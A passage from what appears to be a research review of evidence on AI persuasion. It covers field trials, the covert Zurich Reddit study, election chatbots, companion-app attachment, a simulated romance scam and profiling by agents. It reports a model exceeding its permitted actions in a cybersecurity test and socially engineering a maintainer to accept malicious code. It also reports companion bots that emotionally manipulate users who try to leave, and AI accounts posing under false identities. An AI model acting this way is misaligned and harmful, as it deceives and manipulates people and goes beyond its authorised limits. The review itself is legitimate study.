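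The investors had even less at stake than the donors. Someone who put the maximum into the worse fund could expect to lose about 6p under the experiment's payout rules. People choosing a pension, or deciding how to respond to a real sales call or debt collector, have far more reason to check what an adviser tells them.

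## Evidence from outside paid studies

Exposure is how many people meet a persuasive message or conversation, and how often. Paid studies guarantee it, but a campaign or a company has to find its own audience. Its influence on a population depends on three quantities:

*average shift = share of people who talk × effect on those who talk × share of the effect that lasts*

Most experiments measure only the second and third. An AI system could do better than any canvasser on both and still change little if hardly anyone replies to it. The effect may also differ outside a study, where people can hang up and may have a lot of money at stake.

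### Sales calls and debt collection

Two field studies compared how well AI and human callers got people to pay. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

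This penalty is far larger than most of the labelling experiments found. One likely reason is that a paid participant who learns that a message came from an AI still reads to the end, while a customer on the phone can stop listening. Disclosure may therefore reduce exposure more than it weakens the arguments. But these chatbots followed tight scripts and predate modern language models, and people's expectations of machines have changed a lot since 2019.

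*How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) examines a harder task, calling borrowers with overdue loan payments to get them to repay. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the calls to people six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suggest that borrowers may feel less bound by a promise made to a machine.

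This result conflicts with the donation experiment, in which Claude raised more than professional canvassers did. The AI callers were older systems than Claude Opus 4.6 and spoke instead of typing, either of which could explain the difference. The stakes were also much higher, since a borrower who is short of money has to find the whole payment. No one has yet published a comparable test of the newest models.

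### The covert test on Reddit

In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit the replies that change their minds. The researchers used anonymous accounts to post comments written by a language model. According to Linch, these accounts changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's real users.

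OpenAI had earlier run a milder version of the same test, in which models wrote arguments like those on the forum and contractors rated them. GPT-4o scored at roughly the 78th percentile of human writers, but this figure reflects opinions about quality, while the Zurich figure counts changed minds. The Zurich accounts also used invented identities, an advantage no honest persuader has. One posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

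The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some of them were replying to what they believed was a stranger's account of being raped. The researchers dropped the study after the backlash, so their test never went through the checks that come before publication, and the percentile is best treated as a rough estimate.

Linch considers the study unethical but argues that the lying makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would lie too. That seems right for covert campaigns. But the lying also means that the study measured manipulation as well as persuasion, and nobody can say how the accounts would have done without the false identities. The forum also removed the problem of getting people to read the arguments, because its users come looking for people to argue with them. That makes them about as different from the average voter as paid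 participants are.

### Voters in three real elections

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They recruited voters and randomly assigned them to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiment therefore shows how far an AI can move voters who have agreed to talk with it during a campaign, but not how many would agree.

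Among more than 2,300 participants in the US, a conversation of about six minutes moved preferences between the candidates by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of that effect, or roughly one point, remained about 41 days later. The effects were larger in Poland and in Canada, where they were about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris that a few more facts made little difference.

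Accounts of the American results differ on which side gained more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Science News reports that the pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters by almost four points, and that the pro-Harris AI moved Trump voters by 2.3. Part of the difference may come from the subject of the conversation, because the 3.9-point figure is for conversations about policy, and others were about the candidates' personalities. In both accounts, the largest shift was about four points.

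This effect looks large compared with that of political advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published in *Nature* with the study, puts the realistic effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Tadepalli describes the AI's effects as several times larger than those of typical political adverts.

However, the chatbot figure measures how strongly people prefer a candidate, while the advertising figure measures votes. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 has moved four points but will still vote for Trump. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. It quotes the political scientist Lisa Argyle's explanation that they made people warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

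The other difference is that someone chatting with an AI for six minutes has to pay attention to read and reply, whereas many people look away from an advert. When Chen and colleagues required participants to watch real campaign adverts in the same study as a chatbot, the adverts were about as persuasive as the chatbot. Much of the AI's apparent lead over advertising may therefore come from comparing it with adverts that people mostly ignored.

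### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues tried to measure exposure directly. They started from an old idea in political science that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Nearly all research on AI persuasion is about whether people accept the message. To study whether people receive it, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms in early 2025 inviting people to chat with an AI, and then estimated what it would cost to win a vote that way.

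| How they found people | People who saw the advert | Conversations with at least one user message | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | 14,523 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 | 8,253 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a panel of paid participants | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is based on the assumption that each conversation has the effect Chen and colleagues found about a month after their first experiment, when support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher. At that rate, it takes 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter. The researchers estimate the equivalent cost for conventional video advertising at $100, so the chatbot appears to be cheaper.

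That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that adverts keep only 1% of their effect outside a study. Adverts work less well in the real world than in a study where people have to watch them, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. At 1%, an advert that costs 5 cents per viewing wins one supporter per 2,000 viewings, which gives the $100 figure. At 14%, it would win one per 143 viewings, at a cost of about $7.

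Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for the chatbot, even though they noticed that people from Prolific engaged with it more than people from Meta did. They acknowledge both choices as limitations, so their estimates can't show which method is cheaper.

The evidence for limits on scale is more convincing. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000, if people responded at the same rate. A month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and win about 21,000, even on the pessimistic 1% assumption.

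### Seventy-three people out of 8,000

One number from this work has become the standard evidence that people don't want to discuss politics with a machine. *Science* used it in an August 2026 feature on AI persuasion. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on that feature, summarises the result by saying that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to chat with an AI about politics.

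The figure comes from the second Meta advert that Chen and colleagues ran, and the full sequence is more informative:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Saw the advert offering $1 | 8,253 |
| Opened the survey | 248 |
| Wrote at least one message to the AI | 102 |
| Wrote at least two | 73 |

The 73 are 0.9% of those who saw the advert. Nearly all of the other 8,180 scrolled past it, and many may not have read it, so they can't be counted as refusing to talk politics with an AI. Of the 248 people who opened the survey, 41% wrote something and 29% wrote at least twice. These percentages are better estimates of willingness among people who had noticed the offer, although some had come only for the dollar.

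For a campaign, the reason people don't respond hardly matters. Suppose it contacts a million people and 0.9% of them talk with its AI. That is 9,000 conversations. If each one shifts opinion by 9.4 percentage points, which is in the range that the large British experiments found, the average across the million rises by 0.08 points. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average is then up by about 0.03 points. The same calculation shows how much depends on reach:

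| Share who talk | Average shift straight afterwards (pp) | Average shift after a month (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Everyone | 9.4 | 3.8 |

Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise the first row to 0.07 points after a month. To move the average by a full point for a month, a campaign would need more than a quarter of the population to have the conversation. The calculation also assumes that the people who reply are as easy to persuade as paid participants. If most of those who reply already agree with the campaign, the effect on opinion would be even smaller, though the AI might get more of them to vote.

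### Texting voters in 2026

American campaigns have since tried this on a larger scale. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot from the company Convos to campaign by text for the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The chatbot texted voters whom the group had identified as undecided, told them it was a virtual assistant, and invited questions about Taylor's record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied.

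The reply rate was therefore about 0.9%, almost the same as for the Meta advert. This is partly a coincidence, since one figure counts anyone who replied to a text and the other counts people who wrote at least twice. Both figures come from Defend Our Courts, which had an interest in making the project look successful. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes the replies as "more than 10,000 conversations", but they could include one-word requests to stop texting.

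Taylor won easily, but we can't tell whether the texts helped, because nobody has published a comparison with similar voters who didn't receive them. Defend Our Courts could have made one by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and surveying both groups afterwards. Without such a test, the best available guess uses an effect measured elsewhere. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points straight afterwards. If all 10,000 people had conversations that effective, the texts would have won over about 1,300 of them. That is probably too high, because people are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies and some of the replies must have been very short.

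By the autumn, a growing number of congressional campaigns were using similar tools. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but whose team used chatbots to text voters. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. Not all of them try to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns also use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages, and that some people in the texting industry think AI won't rescue a medium that voters find annoying.

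Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. None of these campaigns compared the AI with human volunteers sending the same texts, so the low reply rates may be due more to the texts being political than to an AI sending them.

### How people judge AI outreach

People might also ignore a campaign's AI because they object to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign with a different position wanted to talk with them about it. The description randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or to persuade. The table gives the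 change in average ratings on a seven-point scale, with the US figure first.

| Rating | AI instead of a person | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
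| Plans to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People disliked the idea of AI outreach and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. The confidence intervals for willingness exclude any change larger than about a fifth of a point. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to object even more to persuasion when an AI did it. They found no sign of this in the US. In the UK, an AI that set out to persuade was less unpopular than the separate penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade would suggest.

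What people say they would do is a weak guide here to what they actually do. Average willingness was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, close to the middle of the scale, yet only about one person in a hundred responded to the adverts and texts. The result also doesn't match the 2019 sales calls, where learning that the caller was a machine drove most buyers away. Imagining a conversation takes no effort, and a difference between human and AI outreach might appear only when people receive a real call.

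The damage to the organisation's reputation could matter more, because it would extend to people who never reply. A campaign that texts a million people and talks with 9,000 also shows the other 991,000 that it uses AI. If even a few of them think worse of the campaign for it, the campaign could lose more support than it gains. No field experiment has measured this effect.

In the UK, however, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk with an AI than with a person. The same pattern was not statistically significant in the US. If the UK finding holds in practice, AI could reach some people whom canvassers rarely reach.

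### The sceptics' case

Simon, Linch and Tadepalli all accept that AI systems are persuasive in experiments but doubt that they have much influence elsewhere. Simon's argument is mainly about attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments, but admits that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current systems are. Tadepalli takes the strongest position, arguing that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now.

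His main evidence is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost badly. If the adverts had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

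This is good evidence that AI-generated adverts didn't transform the election, although Republicans might have lost by more without them. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Marketplace in January that campaigns were using AI for speed and not to persuade voters (*How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI*, 2026). The result is much weaker evidence about conversational AI, because an AI-generated video is a one-way message and has none of the features that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

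The polls can also be wrong by four points for other reasons, so nobody could use them to detect a shift of 0.03 points in the result, or even half a point. Election results can therefore rule out the most dramatic predictions, but they can't distinguish between no effect and one large enough to decide a close race.

Tadepalli's second example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, found a similar gap between prediction and practice in India's 2024 election. In WhatsApp data donated by people in Uttar Pradesh, only about 1.1% of images were AI-generated, and most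 of those were harmless, such as greetings and devotional pictures. But that study counted images, and chatbot text would be far harder to recognise.

Other sceptics doubt that the effect on each person can grow much. According to Huxiu, the *Science* feature quotes the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer as saying he thinks human persuadability is already closer to its ceiling than its floor, because people have been refining persuasion for thousands of years. Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the debunking results, points out that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of it exaggerated.

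### Growing reach and hidden use

The most important reply to the sceptics is that low exposure may be temporary. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to rise as more people use chatbots. Their calculations concern campaigns that have to draw strangers into a conversation, but many people already start conversations with AI systems on their own, as the *Science* feature also notes. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for doesn't need to be drawn in by an advert.

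This changes who would have the influence. A campaign that buys adverts or sends texts would still face a response rate of about 1%, but that limit would not apply to the company that runs a popular chatbot, or to anyone who could alter the chatbot's instructions or training. The exposure objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that campaigns in general will soon be able to change minds with AI, but it does little to rule out a few widely used systems shifting opinion if someone made them take sides.

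A second reply is that covert persuasion is hard to observe. Reports on influence operations describe those that investigators caught, which are likely to be the clumsiest. The Zurich researchers used their accounts to argue with real people for months, and the public found out because the researchers told the forum's moderators, which someone with worse motives would not have done. Tadepalli asks whether anyone sees effective AI persuasion online, but readers would mistake an effective AI comment for an ordinary one from a stranger.

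Covert persuasion is hard to detect, which explains why evidence of it might be missing but isn't evidence that it happens. The same reasoning could support almost any claim about secret influence. A covert campaign also has to get people's attention, just as an open one does. The Reddit test succeeded on a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them, and few places online are like that. It shows that covert AI persuasion can work under favourable conditions, but not how common it is.

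Finally, a small average effect can matter if it is concentrated among people who could decide the outcome. The 9,000 conversations in the earlier example barely move the average across a million people. But if a campaign could hold them with undecided voters in a close district shortly before the vote, a few hundred changed minds might be enough. Defend Our Courts tried roughly this by texting only voters it had identified as undecided, but more than 99% of them didn't reply.

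## The effects of being available at all times

The campaigns that texted voters in 2026 had to interrupt people, and about 99 in 100 ignored the texts. Someone who already uses a chatbot opens it unprompted and often comes back the next day. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that such prolonged, two-way contact gives AI persuasion a new kind of risk. The common description of AI as "always available" covers four different advantages over a human persuader, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

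AI systems are available at any hour. This played no part in the expert comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran only while the human persuaders were online. AI systems can also hold many conversations at once, which increases exposure but not the effect of each conversation. People can do this too, up to a point. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds each manage dozens of chats.

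AI systems also don't get tired. A canvasser's last conversation of the day may be worse than the first, but the published effects are averages over all conversations, so they don't show how much fatigue matters. The person being persuaded can still tire of the AI, and Claude's lead in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues shrank as the questions went on.

The remaining advantage of AI systems is repeated contact with the same person. Several trials have tested repeated contact directly, but they mostly measured how attached people became to an AI, not whether it changed their minds.

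### Four weeks of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person talked with one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, assigned at random. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

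The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity as it wrote. Unlike a written prompt, the vector let them adjust warmth in small steps, and users couldn't override it through conversation. Software also randomly determined whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

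The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
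| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Over the month, participants came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, so they were growing more attached while finding the conversations less rewarding.

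The moderately warm version created the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release was a little less warm than the moderately warm version.

At the end of the month-long study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. In a separate study, people who had talked with the AI only once faced the same choice. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye.

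That 28% shows how many people say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The other 16 points of the 44% may reflect attachment, and those who said goodbye reported far more sadness at parting (66 points against 36). But the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. People who finished the month-long study may also be more conscientious, or may have enjoyed it more. Warmth alone doesn't explain the 44% either, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

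In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen of the AI Security Institute described addiction-like patterns, in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, but they sorted people only by whether their liking and their sadness at parting went up or down, however slightly. If both had moved at random, about a quarter of participants would have shown the pattern anyway. The comparison between warm and cold AIs is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm AI instead of policy with a cold one.

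### Loneliness and help at difficult hours

A month with a warm AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session group suggests the personal conversations didn't help but did no direct harm, although participants were again not randomly assigned between the two studies.

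*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores.

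Participants chose how long to talk, so the result can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week of a study may become lonelier and turn to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Emotional dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that serious dependence affects a minority of users.

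In the survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports that such use is growing among AI users. In a survey of 750 people in the UK published by the Bennett School (2025), about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over a therapist's or trusted friend's, and one in 50 had chosen an AI companion's company over a real person's.

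Access at any hour is most valuable to people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. A person who can't sleep at three in the morning may have no friend they are willing to wake, so the relevant comparison for them is between an AI and no conversation, even if a friend would be better than either. The Bennett School attributes part of the appeal of an "always-on confidant" to how many people are lonely. The four-week trials don't show whether an AI is better than nobody at such times, because participants were asked to talk on a schedule whether or not they needed help.

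The trials offer some hints. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold one did, although the benefit shrank over the month. A brief lift may be all someone wants on a bad night. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness. But constant availability is a benefit only if the replies are safe, and the paper also cites research in which companion apps often responded poorly, and sometimes dangerously, to the few users who disclosed a mental health crisis.

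### Apps that discourage people from leaving

A companion app can continue a conversation after a human friend would want to go to bed. Its developer may also have a reason to prolong conversations, since many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases that grow with use.

De Freitas and colleagues studied what the apps do when a user tries to leave. They found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 12 to 23% of conversations across three sets of real data, and in more than half of some of the longest. They then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, including Replika and Character.ai, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. The companion replied to 37% of 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. Some appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss or described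 physically holding the user back.

The researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, in which manipulative replies to a goodbye increased what people did afterwards, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The ratio probably overstates the practical effect, because people normally do almost nothing more after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. These replies are manipulative in the sense used throughout this report, because they override a decision the user has already made without giving a good reason to change it.

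The tactics also made people who noticed them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. That may lead a company that wants loyal customers to use them less, but it would not deter a scammer who needs a victim's attention for only a few weeks.

### A week-long simulated scam

Romance scams depend on repeated contact. The scammer befriends or courts the victim for weeks before recommending a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding and befriending victims, and they did nearly all of it by text.

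The researchers compared AI with people at this work by asking volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. This appears to be the simulated scam that Prada reported. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks, though the friendships stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

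| Outcome | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of volunteers' messages | 70 to 80% | 20 to 30% |

Volunteers also trusted the AI significantly more (p = .007). One called it "a very good listener".

The AI won even though its messages were meant to be only 10 to 30 words and the software delayed them, split them up and added typing mistakes. It could answer whenever the volunteer wrote, and after a long silence it sent a message to restart the conversation, unless the volunteer seemed to have signed off. Long, instant replies seemed to explain the AI's lead over debaters, but in a friendship constant attention may matter more than the amount of information in each reply. The AI may also have been warmer or better at conversation than the human operators, and the study can't separate these explanations.

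The experiment was very small. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished, so the percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human operator's. Because the same people answered both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = .03, but if one of the four installed only the human's, p = .07.

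The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the tool. The human operators were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and many work under threat of violence.

Criminals already use AI in these scams. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. A minority described pilots in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Insiders said that the scams were still not fully automated because trafficked workers were cheaper than paying for a model. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations the researchers tested, probably because each message looked like ordinary kindness and the harm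 becomes visible only over days or weeks.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

People who use an assistant every day mostly ask it for information or advice, and perhaps neither they nor its developer intends any persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do in such conversations. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had five models discuss them with simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then checked each reply against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

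At least one persuasive technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Appeals to logic were the most common, in 69% of AI replies and 23% of human ones. The AI also relied more on framing, which presents an issue from a particular angle. People used more personal testimony and negative emotion, and occasionally made threats.

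These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement. Almost any useful answer to a request for advice will contain at least one technique, as would a doctor's explanation of why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics. Longer replies also have more room for techniques, and the researchers found that the AI's replies were typically long. The audit didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so it can't show that ordinary AI conversations persuade people more than Reddit does.

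It does show that assistants rarely give bare information. They recommend, reassure and argue even when nobody has told them to. They also give plenty of reasons and evidence, which is the style that worked best in the political experiments. If a model consistently leans towards one answer to a question, its users could therefore hear a competent case for that answer repeatedly, without anyone having planned a campaign.

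A model can also use persuasion to complete a task without being instructed to. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model was meant to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The model went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering, meaning deceptive or manipulative tactics, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

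### What conversations reveal about a person

Repeated contact also gives an AI more information about the user. *IP-Dialog* (2025) reports a test in which people and models read the same 100 samples of past dialogue and inferred personal attributes, such as personality traits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the human annotators. On 50 further questions, including some about users' preferences and decisions, GPT-4o scored 82%, Claude 76% and people 69%. The dialogues were synthetic, however, and their clues may be easier for a model to spot than those in real conversations.

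An AI can also draw information out of people. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes chatbots that researchers built from ordinary models to collect private details. The chatbots used several strategies, including offering something in return, and users revealed up to 12.5 times more personal information to them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every version of the AI, rating their comfort 68 out of 100 on average.

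A persuader may not need a conversation to learn about someone. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers from publicly searchable sources. The agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers estimated that the dossiers would have taken a person a median of 30 hours to compile.

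There is little evidence so far that such knowledge makes arguments much more convincing. Personal data increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points in the large British experiments, and in the four-week trial, an AI that remembered earlier conversations was no more likeable or engaging than one that didn't. Personal facts may be more useful for choosing whom to persuade. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, and that their team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. An AI that can make such judgements cheaply could find the most vulnerable people in a large population, even if its arguments were no more convincing.

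### Whether repeated conversations add up

Most effects in the persuasion experiments come from a single conversation, and they fade over the following months. An AI that talks with the same person again could renew the effect before it disappears. How much this matters depends on whether the effects of separate conversations add together.

Suppose each conversation shifts opinion by 9.4 pp, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the person has one conversation a month. If the effects simply add, the total just after the *n*th conversation is:

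*total = 9.4 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4ⁿ⁻¹)*

This approaches 9.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 15.7 pp. If they don't add, each conversation only restores the original 9.4 pp.

| Time | Effects add (pp) | Effects don't add (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first conversation | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Just after the second | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| Just after the third | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| Just after each one, in the long run | 15.7 | 9.4 |
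| Just before the next one, in the long run | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Even if the effects of repeated conversations didn't accumulate, one conversation a month would keep the effect at or above 3.8 percentage points, whereas the effect of a single conversation would fade to 0.6 points after three months.

The assumption that the effects add is untested, and it can't hold in general. If it did, weekly conversations would produce a shift of about 46 pp at the same rate of fading, and daily ones a shift of more than 300 pp on a 100-point scale. A second conversation about a subject will probably repeat some of the first, and people who were easy to convince will already have shifted their views. People may also grow more resistant, as the quiz takers did after Claude argued against answers they were sure of. In that case, later conversations might not restore even the original 9.4 pp shift.

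On the other hand, some beliefs may shift only after repeated contact. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who talked with a warm AI every day for four weeks were then 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious than those who talked with a cold one. Among participants who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. But the researchers measured this group a month after the conversation, whereas they measured the daily group at the end of the four weeks. A single conversation might have had a similar effect that faded before it was measured.

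A fair test would compare people who discussed the same issue with an AI every month with people who had only the final conversation, so that both groups had talked with it equally recently. Kirk and colleagues have already collected some relevant data. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for one side, and participants rated their support before and after each conversation. All participants also faced weekly attempts to influence their moral judgements and to get them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to publish those results separately.

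Repetition would do little for a campaign that can't get people to reply. If 0.9% of the population talked with its AI every month and the effects added fully, the shift in average opinion just after each round would be 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.08. Repetition could matter far more for an assistant that millions of people already use every day, but the effects of daily conversations can't simply be added together, so the size of that effect is unknown.

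## How knowledge passes between AI systems

An assistant that talks with millions of people could learn from those conversations which arguments work, and its developer could then pass what it learned on to every copy. This is separate from how quickly an AI informs the person it is talking to, because a chatbot can fill a screen with facts in a second even if it has learned nothing since its release.

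### Hinton's argument and its forerunners

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known argument that AI systems are far better than people at sharing knowledge. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network influence each other. Any suitable computer that loads the same weights runs the same model. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) called such a model "immortal" because it doesn't depend on particular hardware.

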